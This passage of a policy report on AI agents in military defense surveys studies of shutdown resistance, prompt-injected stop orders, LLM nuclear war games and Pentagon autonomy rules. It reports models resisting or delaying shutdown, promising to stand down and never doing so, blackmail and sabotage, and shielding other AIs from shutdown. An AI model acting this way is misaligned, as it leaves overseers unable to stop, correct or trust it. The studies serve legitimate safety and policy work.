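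*SurvAIval* covers a wider range of decisions. In 142 scenarios, a simulated person leaves an agent to decide something about itself, such as whether to stop, hand over to a replacement or give up access. Across 15 models, agents acted against the outcome their user needed in 26.4% of nearly 7,000 runs. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The count includes cases in which an agent protested and then complied, or handed the decision back to the person. Claude Haiku 5.5 often handed the decision back, which a commander might welcome.

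The agents cited their own fate in 37% of these cases and their task in 30%. When the scenario threatened the agent with restriction instead of permanent deletion, cases citing the agent's own fate fell from 10% of all runs to 3%, while those citing the task stayed at 12%. When the work was less likely to fail without the agent, cases citing the task fell by about half, while the others did not change.

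Concern for other people could also make models resist more often. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs. When the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, the agent resisted in 54%.

A ship's only defensive agent is in the same position as the agent with the clinic's notes. A second system that can take over would weaken the agent's reason to stay on and the captain's reason to keep a faulty agent running.

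The benchmark also compared cases where the agent had to carry out the step itself with cases where the step would happen unless the agent interfered. When the agent had to act, it usually agreed and then put the step off, and 82% of the cases of self-preservation blocked the outcome. When the step would happen without the agent, fewer than half did. Overall, in 35% of the cases, the agent promised to take the step and never took it. An officer who reads that an agent is standing down would need an independent way to confirm it.

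### Stop requests, genuine and forged

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested responses to stop orders more directly in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted a stop request at different points in recordings of software work and noted how a model responded. They ran 63,000 of these tests on seven recent models. Before deciding, a model could ask for a check of the request's digital signature.

The models failed to stop in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate on any set, at 11.7%, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. In recordings of real developers' work, about 61% of the failures came after a signature check had shown that the request was genuine. Some models tried to finish or submit their work before stopping.

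Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller version without signatures. In a separate test, they hid stop requests in the files and query results that the agents read, and counted stopping as a mistake. The table gives the results for one set of tasks, done at a computer's command line.

| Model | Ignored a stop request, with signature check | Ignored a stop request, without signature check | Obeyed a planted request |
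|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

When stop orders were unsigned, the models that were hardest to fool with fake orders also tended to ignore real ones from their owners. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped when it should have, but an enemy could usually stop it too by inserting a sentence into its data. Fable 5 resisted fake orders but tended to ignore real ones, a problem that the signature check largely solved. This is the best experimental support for authenticating stop orders, although DeepSeek V4 Pro did no better with the check.

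Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses anything an agent does before the request arrives. An agent that talked its operator out of sending the request would get a perfect score.

The timing of a stop signal may also affect whether a model obeys it. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) compared signals sent at the start of a job with signals sent in the middle. Obedience varied by model in both cases and was weaker in the middle of a job. Only enforcement from outside the model was reliable.

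Models may also protect each other. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a University of California study that gave seven models orders that would shut down another AI if carried out, and found that models defied them. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that one possible explanation was a general aversion to harming other agents. If cooperating agents like AICA's had the same tendency, an owner could not rely on one agent to remove another.

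### Training as a cause

Palisade's preferred explanation for its results is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and developers reward the attempts that succeed. Math and programming suit this method because a computer can check the answers.

Suppose a model earns a point only for finishing a training task, and in one task out of a hundred, an instruction gets in the way of finishing. On that task, the model scores 1 if it ignores the instruction and 0 if it obeys. Training then favors ignoring the instruction, although no developer intended that. Palisade called this the most likely explanation but said more work was needed to find out whether it was correct.

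Some older evidence links shutdown avoidance to training. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained more on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. But the study used questionnaires, and people's ratings are a different kind of reward from a correct math answer.

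Anthropic explained its blackmail results differently. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally encouraged the behavior, but concluded that a gap in safety training was mostly responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, so it did not prepare the model to act as an agent with tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model reverted to patterns in the text it had first learned from, which probably included science fiction about dangerous AI.

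Their main evidence is that better safety training helped, and that later reinforcement learning did not undo the gains. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, while examples that also discussed the values behind the decision reduced it to about 3%.

Both explanations may be correct, since they concern different behavior. Rewarding a model for finishing tasks could plausibly train it to keep working through a shutdown notice, but it is less obvious how this would train it to blackmail people. A cleaner test would train two copies of a model identically, except that one could earn full reward for stopping when told, and then compare them.

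Either cause could affect a model that a military trains further for defense. If its exercises reward it only for repelling attacks, they recreate the incentive that Palisade suspects. If its safety training never covered combat, it will have the kind of gap that Anthropic found. Engineers could include stop orders in the exercises and give full credit for obeying them, but no bonus, because a bonus would reward the model for provoking stop orders.

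Experiments would need to include some scenarios that are kept out of training. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from those, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received this training.

### A stop order in the middle of an attack

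No public experiment appears to have put a model in charge of a defense, sent it a stop order during an attack and measured whether it obeyed. None appears to have compared the same model with more and less defensive authority either. Lynch and colleagues mention that Gemini 3.1 Pro also committed sabotage in the role of a cybersecurity agent, but they present this as an additional case rather than a comparison. Militaries may have run such tests without publishing them.

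One of the stop requests that Biyani and colleagues used comes closest to time-critical defense. It told the agent that an important system had failed and that the response needed the agent's resources. In the tests on developers' recordings, Kimi K3 ignored this request 7.4% of the time, compared with 1.8% for all stop requests. Models that ignored it usually questioned whether it was genuine. But the emergency in that test is a reason for the agent to stop, whereas an agent defending against an attack would have a reason to continue and better grounds for suspecting that the request was forged.

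In the stop-order calculation, A is the harm done by stopping when the order is forged. Most existing tests keep A close to zero, because abandoning a quiz or a software repair harms nobody. A model might obey in all of them and still resist when stopping seemed likely to lead to deaths. The clinic's notes suggest that resistance rises with the stakes, but in that scenario there was time to make a copy first. Existing tests also rarely impose a deadline of a few seconds, which might be too short to check a signature.

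A better experiment would put a model in charge of a simulated network and vary three conditions independently: whether it can act or only recommend, whether an attack is under way, and whether a backup is ready to take over. If resistance rose during attacks but disappeared when there was a backup, the model would probably be protecting the network. If resistance persisted despite the backup but fell when the model was told it would be restarted later, self-preservation would be a better explanation. Researchers could then repeat the runs with instructions that give stop orders priority, to see how much of the resistance came from ambiguous instructions.

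Three conditions with two settings each give eight combinations. Reliably distinguishing a 2% disobedience rate from a 4% rate takes about 1,100 independent runs per combination, or roughly 9,000 per model. Biyani and colleagues have already run that many stop tests on each of their seven models.

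## AI models in command of simulated wars

Researchers have put language models in charge of armies and nuclear weapons in war games, mainly to find out whether the models escalate. The main studies can't measure shutdown resistance because nobody in them orders a model to stop. But they do record the models' explanations of what they are defending when they choose force, and how those choices change as time runs out.

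The best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), is now mostly of historical interest. In it, eight copies of the same model ran eight fictional nations for 14 turns, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models and told them that their actions would have real-world consequences. All five escalated early on, but most rarely used nuclear weapons. In the scenario that began without a conflict, nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. The exception was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear strikes, and it justified one with "We have it! Let's use it." According to *AI Researchers Must Help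 Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues got similar results from 12 newer models in 2025.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, simulated longer crises with more capable models in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, against each other and against copies of themselves. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed state. On every turn it assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

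In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for military targets on the battlefield. In the other game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Claude used tactical weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Models threatened to destroy cities in about three-quarters of the games, but only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

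The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight concessions among their 30 options. The mildest action they took, returning their forces to where they had started, made up 6.9% of choices. When one side made a nuclear move of any kind, including a threat, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The rules of the game explain part of this. The side that chose the more forceful action on a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a side that conceded would normally have lost territory at once. Threats against cities also counted for much less until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, so a side that wanted its threats to count had a reason to use one.

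An accident rule pushed the results further toward escalation. The simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing each nuclear move with one up to three steps more severe. A critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 of these accidents and notes that none made an action milder. Accidents caused two of the three all-out wars by replacing less extreme moves that GPT-5.2 had chosen. But they can't explain the lack of concessions, because the rule applied only to nuclear moves.

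### What deadlines changed

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 ended after 12 to 20 turns if nobody had won by then, and the side with more territory won. Actions in the table are scored on Payne's scale, where 100 is all-out conventional war, 450 is a tactical nuclear strike and 1,000 is a nuclear attack on cities. The wins do not include games between copies of the same model.

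| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Only GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons one time in six without a deadline and every time with one. It started winning partly because its opponents had learned to predict restraint.

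Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories that came with them. In two of the four deadline scenarios, the model read that losing would mean the destruction of its nation or regime, which could have produced the same change. The clearest evidence that the deadline itself had an effect comes from a scenario about mining rights, where the state's survival was not at stake. Whoever held more territory after 15 turns would get all the mineral deposits. On the last turn, GPT-5.2 wrote that "we are currently behind, and there is no future turn to recover," and launched a tactical nuclear strike.

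In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) isolated the effect more cleanly. Two copies of a model repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. Attacking a passive opponent was the best outcome and being attacked while passive was the worst, but mutual peace was better than mutual war. Each of four models played 20 games under each set of conditions. When the players didn't know how long the game could last, 65% of games ended in war. When they knew the limit was ten rounds, all of the games ended in war. When the length was unknown but the players could send each other messages, 42.5% did.

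Game theory predicts that a known ending encourages early attacks. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so each side does better by attacking. Both sides can foresee that, which removes the reason for restraint in the round before, and so on back to the first. In Chupilkin's games with a known ending, war came after an average of fewer than two peaceful rounds.

Unlike the Gravely's crew, the models did not have to answer within seconds, but after these deadlines they had no later turn in which to recover. Their position was closer to that of a defensive system whose authority expires at a fixed hour. A time limit gives such a system less reason to resist a stop order, but it might also encourage the system to use force while it still can. Its owners could reduce that risk by having another system or an officer take over when the authority expires, so that the outcome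 doesn't depend on what the first system does before its time runs out. Neither study tested this.

### Fear as a restraint

*The danger of AI in war*, an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, argues that an AI may not stop where a frightened leader would, because it has no survival instinct. People fight to survive, but their wish to survive also gives them a reason to negotiate. This concern is the opposite of the one discussed so far, that a machine will value its own operation too much.

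Payne considers a similar explanation for his results. The models discussed nuclear war with little sign of horror, whereas intense fear influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Zhao, a Princeton scholar quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026), suspects that the problem goes beyond missing emotions, and that models may not understand stakes as people do.

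Arkin argued that robots without fear could be more restrained than soldiers. This is compatible with the view that fear can keep leaders from starting a nuclear war. Fear encourages a soldier to shoot at an approaching stranger because shooting may remove a danger to himself. Starting a nuclear war usually puts a leader in greater danger, so a fearful leader has reason to wait. However, a leader who believes that enemy missiles are about to launch may be afraid of waiting.

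War games are a poor test of the Strategist's argument, even when people play them, because the human players aren't in danger either. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared 214 national security experts with three older OpenAI models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The experts played in teams, and each model simulated whole teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use an AI weapon for targeting. The models were therefore more aggressive than the experts in some ways and more cautious in others. If fear of death explains any of the difference, it can only be through habits the experts brought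 to the game.

One of Payne's games also shows that a model can be cautious without being afraid. In a scenario where intelligence reports warned of an imminent nuclear attack and the instructions urged the model to strike first, Claude first returned its forces to their starting positions. It reasoned that the intelligence was only moderately reliable and that acting on it could provoke the attack. Petrov distrusted his warning for similar reasons. In the same scenario, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack on GPT-5.2 by the fourth turn.

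### What the models were protecting

The models in the simulated wars of *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning. The passages Payne quotes are mostly about the state, its territory and its reputation. Claude, playing a declining power, wrote of the risk that looking weak would invite challenges around the world. GPT-5.2 called a nuclear escalation "rational under existential stakes," meaning the stakes for the fictional country.

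Some passages sound more personal. Claude warned of a defeat that would "end my personal legacy and the state's global dominance," meaning the legacy of the leader it was playing. GPT-5.2 cited the danger of a coup, but it had been told in its instructions that the enemy was preparing one. Gemini threatened that "we either win together or perish together." A leader who wanted to live would not say that lightly, though Gemini may have been bluffing. No model mentions being shut down, deleted or replaced in any of the quoted passages.

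Protecting the assigned side and its forces is the task the model has been given. Lamparth and colleagues ran their game with and without presidential orders to protect American service members first, then limit damage to the fleet, and then avoid escalation. With the orders, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o recommended holding fire less often. This matters for anyone who writes orders for such a system, but it isn't evidence of self-preservation in the model.

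It isn't evidence against that either, because losing a war did not mean being switched off, so the games gave the models no reason to think about their own operation. A better test would separately vary whether the state survives and whether the computers running the model survive. If the model became more cautious when its computers were at risk, that would support the Strategist's view that caring about survival is a restraint. If it attacked sooner, self-preservation would be the greater danger.

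The two kinds of protection could merge in a real system. A model told that it is the commander and will be removed if defeated may treat any removal as a defeat. The simulated leaders in Payne's study also had no superiors who could order them to stand down. A military could avoid both problems by describing an agent as a staff officer whom others can relieve at any time, but it would need to test whether the description changes the agent's behavior.

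### Instructions, wording and real commands

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that the goals set in a game may cause more escalation than the models do. Its AI players set their own aims and could describe any move they liked. They managed two border crises without going to war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used when League and Dawson instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran only a few games, so this is still a hypothesis, but it fits the mining scenario. If it is right, defensive systems may be prone to escalation, because they will always have an assigned goal.

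Panda and Reddie (2026) offer another explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They point out that the public literature on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve but contains much less about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it. Models learn from these texts, not from the more doubtful discussions officials hold in private.

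Payne's instructions for playing one of the two leaders described that leader as unpredictable and dramatic, so Gemini was partly repeating them when it talked about using unpredictability as a tool. The instructions can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 sometimes played the same leader and never adopted unpredictability as a strategy.

The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions about nuclear policy. In the questions about crises, the models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers and to threaten nuclear use in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

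Part of the gap between that 2% and Payne's 95% comes from counting answers in one study and games in the other. A game in Payne's study had about 31 choices on average, counting both sides. If each choice has a probability q of being a nuclear strike, and the choices are independent, the chance of at least one strike in a game is

1 − (1 − q)³¹.

With q at 2%, the probability is 47%, and at 9% it is about 95%. Real choices in a crisis aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a model that rarely chooses nuclear weapons on any one occasion can still use them in most long crises.

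Small changes in wording also affected the answers, as did the language the models reasoned in. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, three of the eight models chose nuclear threats or use 4 to 8 percentage points more often. They always added the two ideas together, so it is unclear which one mattered. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, in a game where only the model's side has nuclear weapons and the enemy can't retaliate.

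No country is known to have built a command system like the ones in these games. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he adds that models already advise human strategists. In that role, inconsistency may be a more immediate problem than aggression. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and on 24% of the questions about crises, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something milder in others. An officer with time to ask only once would not see that the answers varied.

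## Rules that keep a person in the decision

American policy, set out in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it does not require a person to approve each shot. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and its replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), both use that phrase. A captain who expects missiles overnight and switches a Phalanx gun to automatic at dusk may have exercised appropriate judgment even if nobody approves what the gun shoots at midnight.

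The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected, and an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets by itself once someone activates it. Phalanx is autonomous by this definition, even though its crew can stop it. Operators of supervised weapons like Phalanx must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur," but the directive gives no specific time limit.

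Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to Breaking Defense (2023). Instead, it requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They check that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended, and that it otherwise breaks off or requests an operator's input. They also check that operators have clear procedures for switching functions off, and that the weapon has anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity. The shutdown and security requirements can conflict, as they did in the design of the cyber agent AICA, because protection against an intruder may also obstruct the owner. The directive requires both and leaves engineers to reconcile them.

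The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. A provision summarized by ETO AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days and explain the waiver.

### The exemption for time-critical defense

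Many of the weapons discussed so far would not need the senior review, because both versions exempt supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks." A saturation attack uses so many weapons that it overwhelms the defense.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised defense of crewed bases, ships and vehicles | Exempt against time-critical or saturation attacks | Exempt on the same condition, even if the weapon is elsewhere on a network |
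| Supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Exempt, with no condition about the kind of attack |
| Targets the exempt weapons may select | Anything except people | Equipment ("materiel") only |
| Armed uncrewed systems that lose contact | Semi-autonomous ones must not select new targets | No equivalent rule |
| Cyber capabilities | Outside the directive | Outside the directive |

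The exemption removes only the senior review. The weapon still has to pass tests and a legal review, and its operators must have a way to deactivate it.

The exemption is easy to defend for a gun like Phalanx. Navies have decades of experience with such guns. The target is normally a missile with nobody aboard, and the crew may die if the gun doesn't fire. Review by three officials in Washington would not give a captain more time to decide, and it could delay a software change that the fleet needs against a new missile.

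The case is weaker for a weapon that operates near friendly aircraft. Allowing it to target only equipment protects people only if it identifies its targets correctly, and the Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003 began when computers classified crewed aircraft as missiles.

The exemption also depends on how a military uses the weapon, not on how the weapon makes its choices. If a navy replaced a gun's fixed rules with a learned agent that could plan, the new version would still not need senior review as long as it defended the same ship under supervision. Yet the agent, unlike the old software, might be able to foresee a shutdown. Ordinary testing might still reveal a problem, because the directive requires testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior," but they would have to think of sending stop orders during a simulated attack.

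The exemption for uncrewed vessels is the hardest to justify. By the calculation used for Patriot, if losing a crewed ship would be ten times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, firing is worthwhile when the attack is more than about 9% likely to be real. If losing an uncrewed boat would be only a hundredth as bad as that mistake, the threshold is 99%. Firing to defend the boat should therefore require much stronger evidence, yet the directive requires a time-critical or saturation attack for the ship but not for the boat.

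The Pentagon has some reasons for this. An uncrewed boat may be protecting a crewed ship or carrying equipment that an enemy wants to capture, and a fleet of boats that anyone can destroy cheaply is not much use. An operator also still has to supervise. But the weapon here defends a machine with nobody aboard, so this officially permits designed-in self-protection. It gives up part of the advantage Arkin saw in robots, which is that commanders can accept losing them.

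### Losing contact

The 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous armed uncrewed systems to ensure that the systems would not select and attack new targets by themselves if they lost contact with their operators. For example, if an operator assigns a drone two radar trucks as targets and an enemy then jams the link, the drone may attack those two trucks, but not a third that it finds on the way.

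This is a fail-safe rule, the reverse of the fail-deadly trigger in Perimeter, where silence helps to release the missiles. A design had to follow the rule only to skip the senior review, and officials could approve one that broke it.

The rule does not appear in the 2023 text. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails now counts as having an autonomous mode, so it needs senior approval unless an exemption applies. An exemption may well cover an uncrewed boat defending itself. The text still has a more general requirement that a weapon must stop or get an operator's input if it can't keep to its commander's limits. This safeguard is strong if the limit is ten minutes but weak if the order is to defend the boat until Friday, because the weapon can follow that order for days without human input.

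Cyber agents do not have to meet even that requirement. AICA makes its own decisions when headquarters does not respond, and nothing in the directive would prevent this.

### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum signed on June 5, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest public text.

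The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also says no company may be able to disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the background as a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance.

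There is a good argument that a company should not hold the off switch for a country's defenses. But the company may be the first to learn that its model ignores some stop orders. Under the memorandum, it could warn the Pentagon but would then have to rely on officials to act, even if they badly needed the system. The government therefore needs its own specialists who can recognize such a fault, and officers willing to do without the system while somebody fixes it.

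Specialists also disagree about which systems the new version should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the existing definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon in its own right. The question is practical because US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System during the 2026 war with Iran, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Under the directive, an officer who accepts a target proposed by software counts as having selected it, however little thought the officer gave it.

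Congress may settle some of this by law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would require supervision by human operators, a way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The bill would also set up a database of failures and near misses. Such a database could have helped the Patriot crews who never heard about the false tracks in Jordan. Liang called the bill's prospects uncertain and noted that the Pentagon's testing office, which would enforce much of it, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. A congressional watchdog reported in October that AI projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's existing guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

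### Human control of nuclear weapons

The commitments for nuclear weapons are firmer, but brief. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. A federal statute also bars AI from undermining the principle that carrying out such decisions "requires positive human action," as the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control* puts it.

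An officer who turns a key because a computer recommended it has taken a positive human action. The 2022 policy goes further because it also covers the information that reaches the president, and it is unusual in mentioning the end of nuclear use as well as the start. The Senate committee's bill would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing the targets. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit AI from choosing them.

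In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments did not say how much of the work leading up to that decision a machine could do, and they set up no way to check compliance.

Four of the five major nuclear powers have said in some form that humans should control nuclear decisions. Participants in a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) said these countries had not agreed on what that means in practice. The participants also knew of no established way to assess proposals for adding AI to nuclear command systems. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, illustrated the problem in 2024 when he said that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us," as TechSpot reports,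 and also that AI would improve the systems that support those decisions.

An AI's summary can determine a president's decision if the president has six minutes and sees nothing else. An article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that preventing a machine from taking over nuclear weapons does little to reduce the risk of unintended launches. People controlled the launch decision during all the false alarms of 1979 to 1983.

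Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Given the false alarms, one safeguard could be for officers to insist on seeing raw sensor data next to any AI summary, and another could be to send them satellite and radar data through separate software. Countries could also promise that losing contact will never give a machine authority to launch. Other countries would struggle to verify any of this, since no government will let a rival inspect its command software.

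A fail-safe review avoids that difficulty because a country conducts it on its own forces. Independent experts look for ways an accident, a false warning, a cyberattack or an unauthorized person could lead to nuclear use, and recommend fixes. The United States held such a review in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defense act for fiscal year 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, has urged every nuclear-armed state to conduct one.

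A good review could have found the fault behind the false alarm of June 1980 from the design alone, because NORAD's test messages had the same format as its attack reports. For a command system that uses AI, reviewers could run simulated false alarms to see whether officers catch them, and test whether an order to stand down gets through when parts of the network have failed. The findings would remain secret, so other countries would have to take them on trust. But each country would be safer if it fixed its own faults, whether or not its rivals did the same.

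### Three safeguards from nuclear command

Nuclear forces have the longest record of keeping great destructive power under the control of a few people. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) asks which of their methods could work for an army of autonomous machines.

He worries that replacing soldiers with perfectly loyal machines would remove a protection. Soldiers mostly obey, but an officer can question an order that makes no sense, carry it out slowly or refuse it as plainly unlawful. If one person directs a thousand drones through a few layers of software, a hacker, a coup plotter or a misaligned system needs to take over only that one position to control all of them.

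The first safeguard, which Torges calls integrity of command, uses cryptographic authentication and hardened communications to ensure that the force acts only on genuine orders. The second, containment, limits how much of the force any one position can reach and avoids a weakness that all parts share. The third, soundness of command, is a check on orders that are genuine but wrong. It might require two people to agree before the force attacks, or let subordinates refuse an order on narrow grounds such as illegality.

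Torges expects commanders to adopt the first two willingly because both protect their control of the force. They often resist the third because it constrains them, yet it usually requires their consent. Schwartz and Horowitz hoped that leaders' reluctance to give up control would prevent an automated dead hand. Torges's argument implies that the same reluctance may also make leaders unwilling to share the decision with a colleague.

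The first two safeguards also help with a machine that guards its own operation. Authentication makes it less likely to reject a genuine stop order, and containment limits the damage if it ignores one. But they protect whoever holds the keys. If a legislature or a court orders a military to stop using a system and the commander who holds the keys disagrees, strong authentication will keep the system obeying the commander. Others can stop it only if they already have a key.

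The third safeguard needs care, because a machine that may refuse orders might also refuse to stop. Designers could avoid this by letting the machine refuse only orders to use force. They could also require two people to start an attack but let any one of several people end it.

Suppose each person with authority to stop the system has a 10% chance of being out of reach and a 1% chance of being an enemy agent. With one such person, there is a 10% chance that nobody can stop the system. With three, if these chances are independent, that falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of them could switch off the defense for the enemy rises to about 3%. This is probably a good trade for a system that can retaliate, but it may not be for a ship's last gun, and the captain might prefer to be one of only two people who can stop it.

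Some current AI models ignore genuine stop orders, unlike the perfectly loyal machines Torges describes. Commanders therefore have a selfish reason to test obedience, and if Torges's argument is right, disobedience is the part of the problem they are most likely to take seriously.

### Whether the person is really deciding

All these rules depend on people sometimes using their authority to say no. Experiments on automation bias show how unreliable this can be.

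The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by having students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computerized aid and some without. Both groups could read the gauges, which were always right, but the aid sometimes made mistakes. When it failed to point out an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65% of the time.

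In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then tested whether they changed their answers when a human analyst or an AI gave advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more relied on it too readily, and this overreliance leveled off among people who knew the most.

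If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could leave them more trusting than no course would. Petrov, who had worked on his system's software, fits the pattern of caution among experts. But Horowitz and Kahn measured people's knowledge rather than assigning it, so something else about the experts may explain their caution. The participants were also members of the public, who had no crew to protect and no superior to answer to.

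Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studies automation, argues in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) that people tend not to look for evidence against a computer's answer, and that time pressure can make this worse. She therefore advises against high levels of automation in military command, where conditions change and no decision aid is perfectly reliable. That advice suits a Patriot crew, which may have a minute to tell missiles from friendly aircraft, but it couldn't have helped the Gravely, whose gun had about five seconds to respond.

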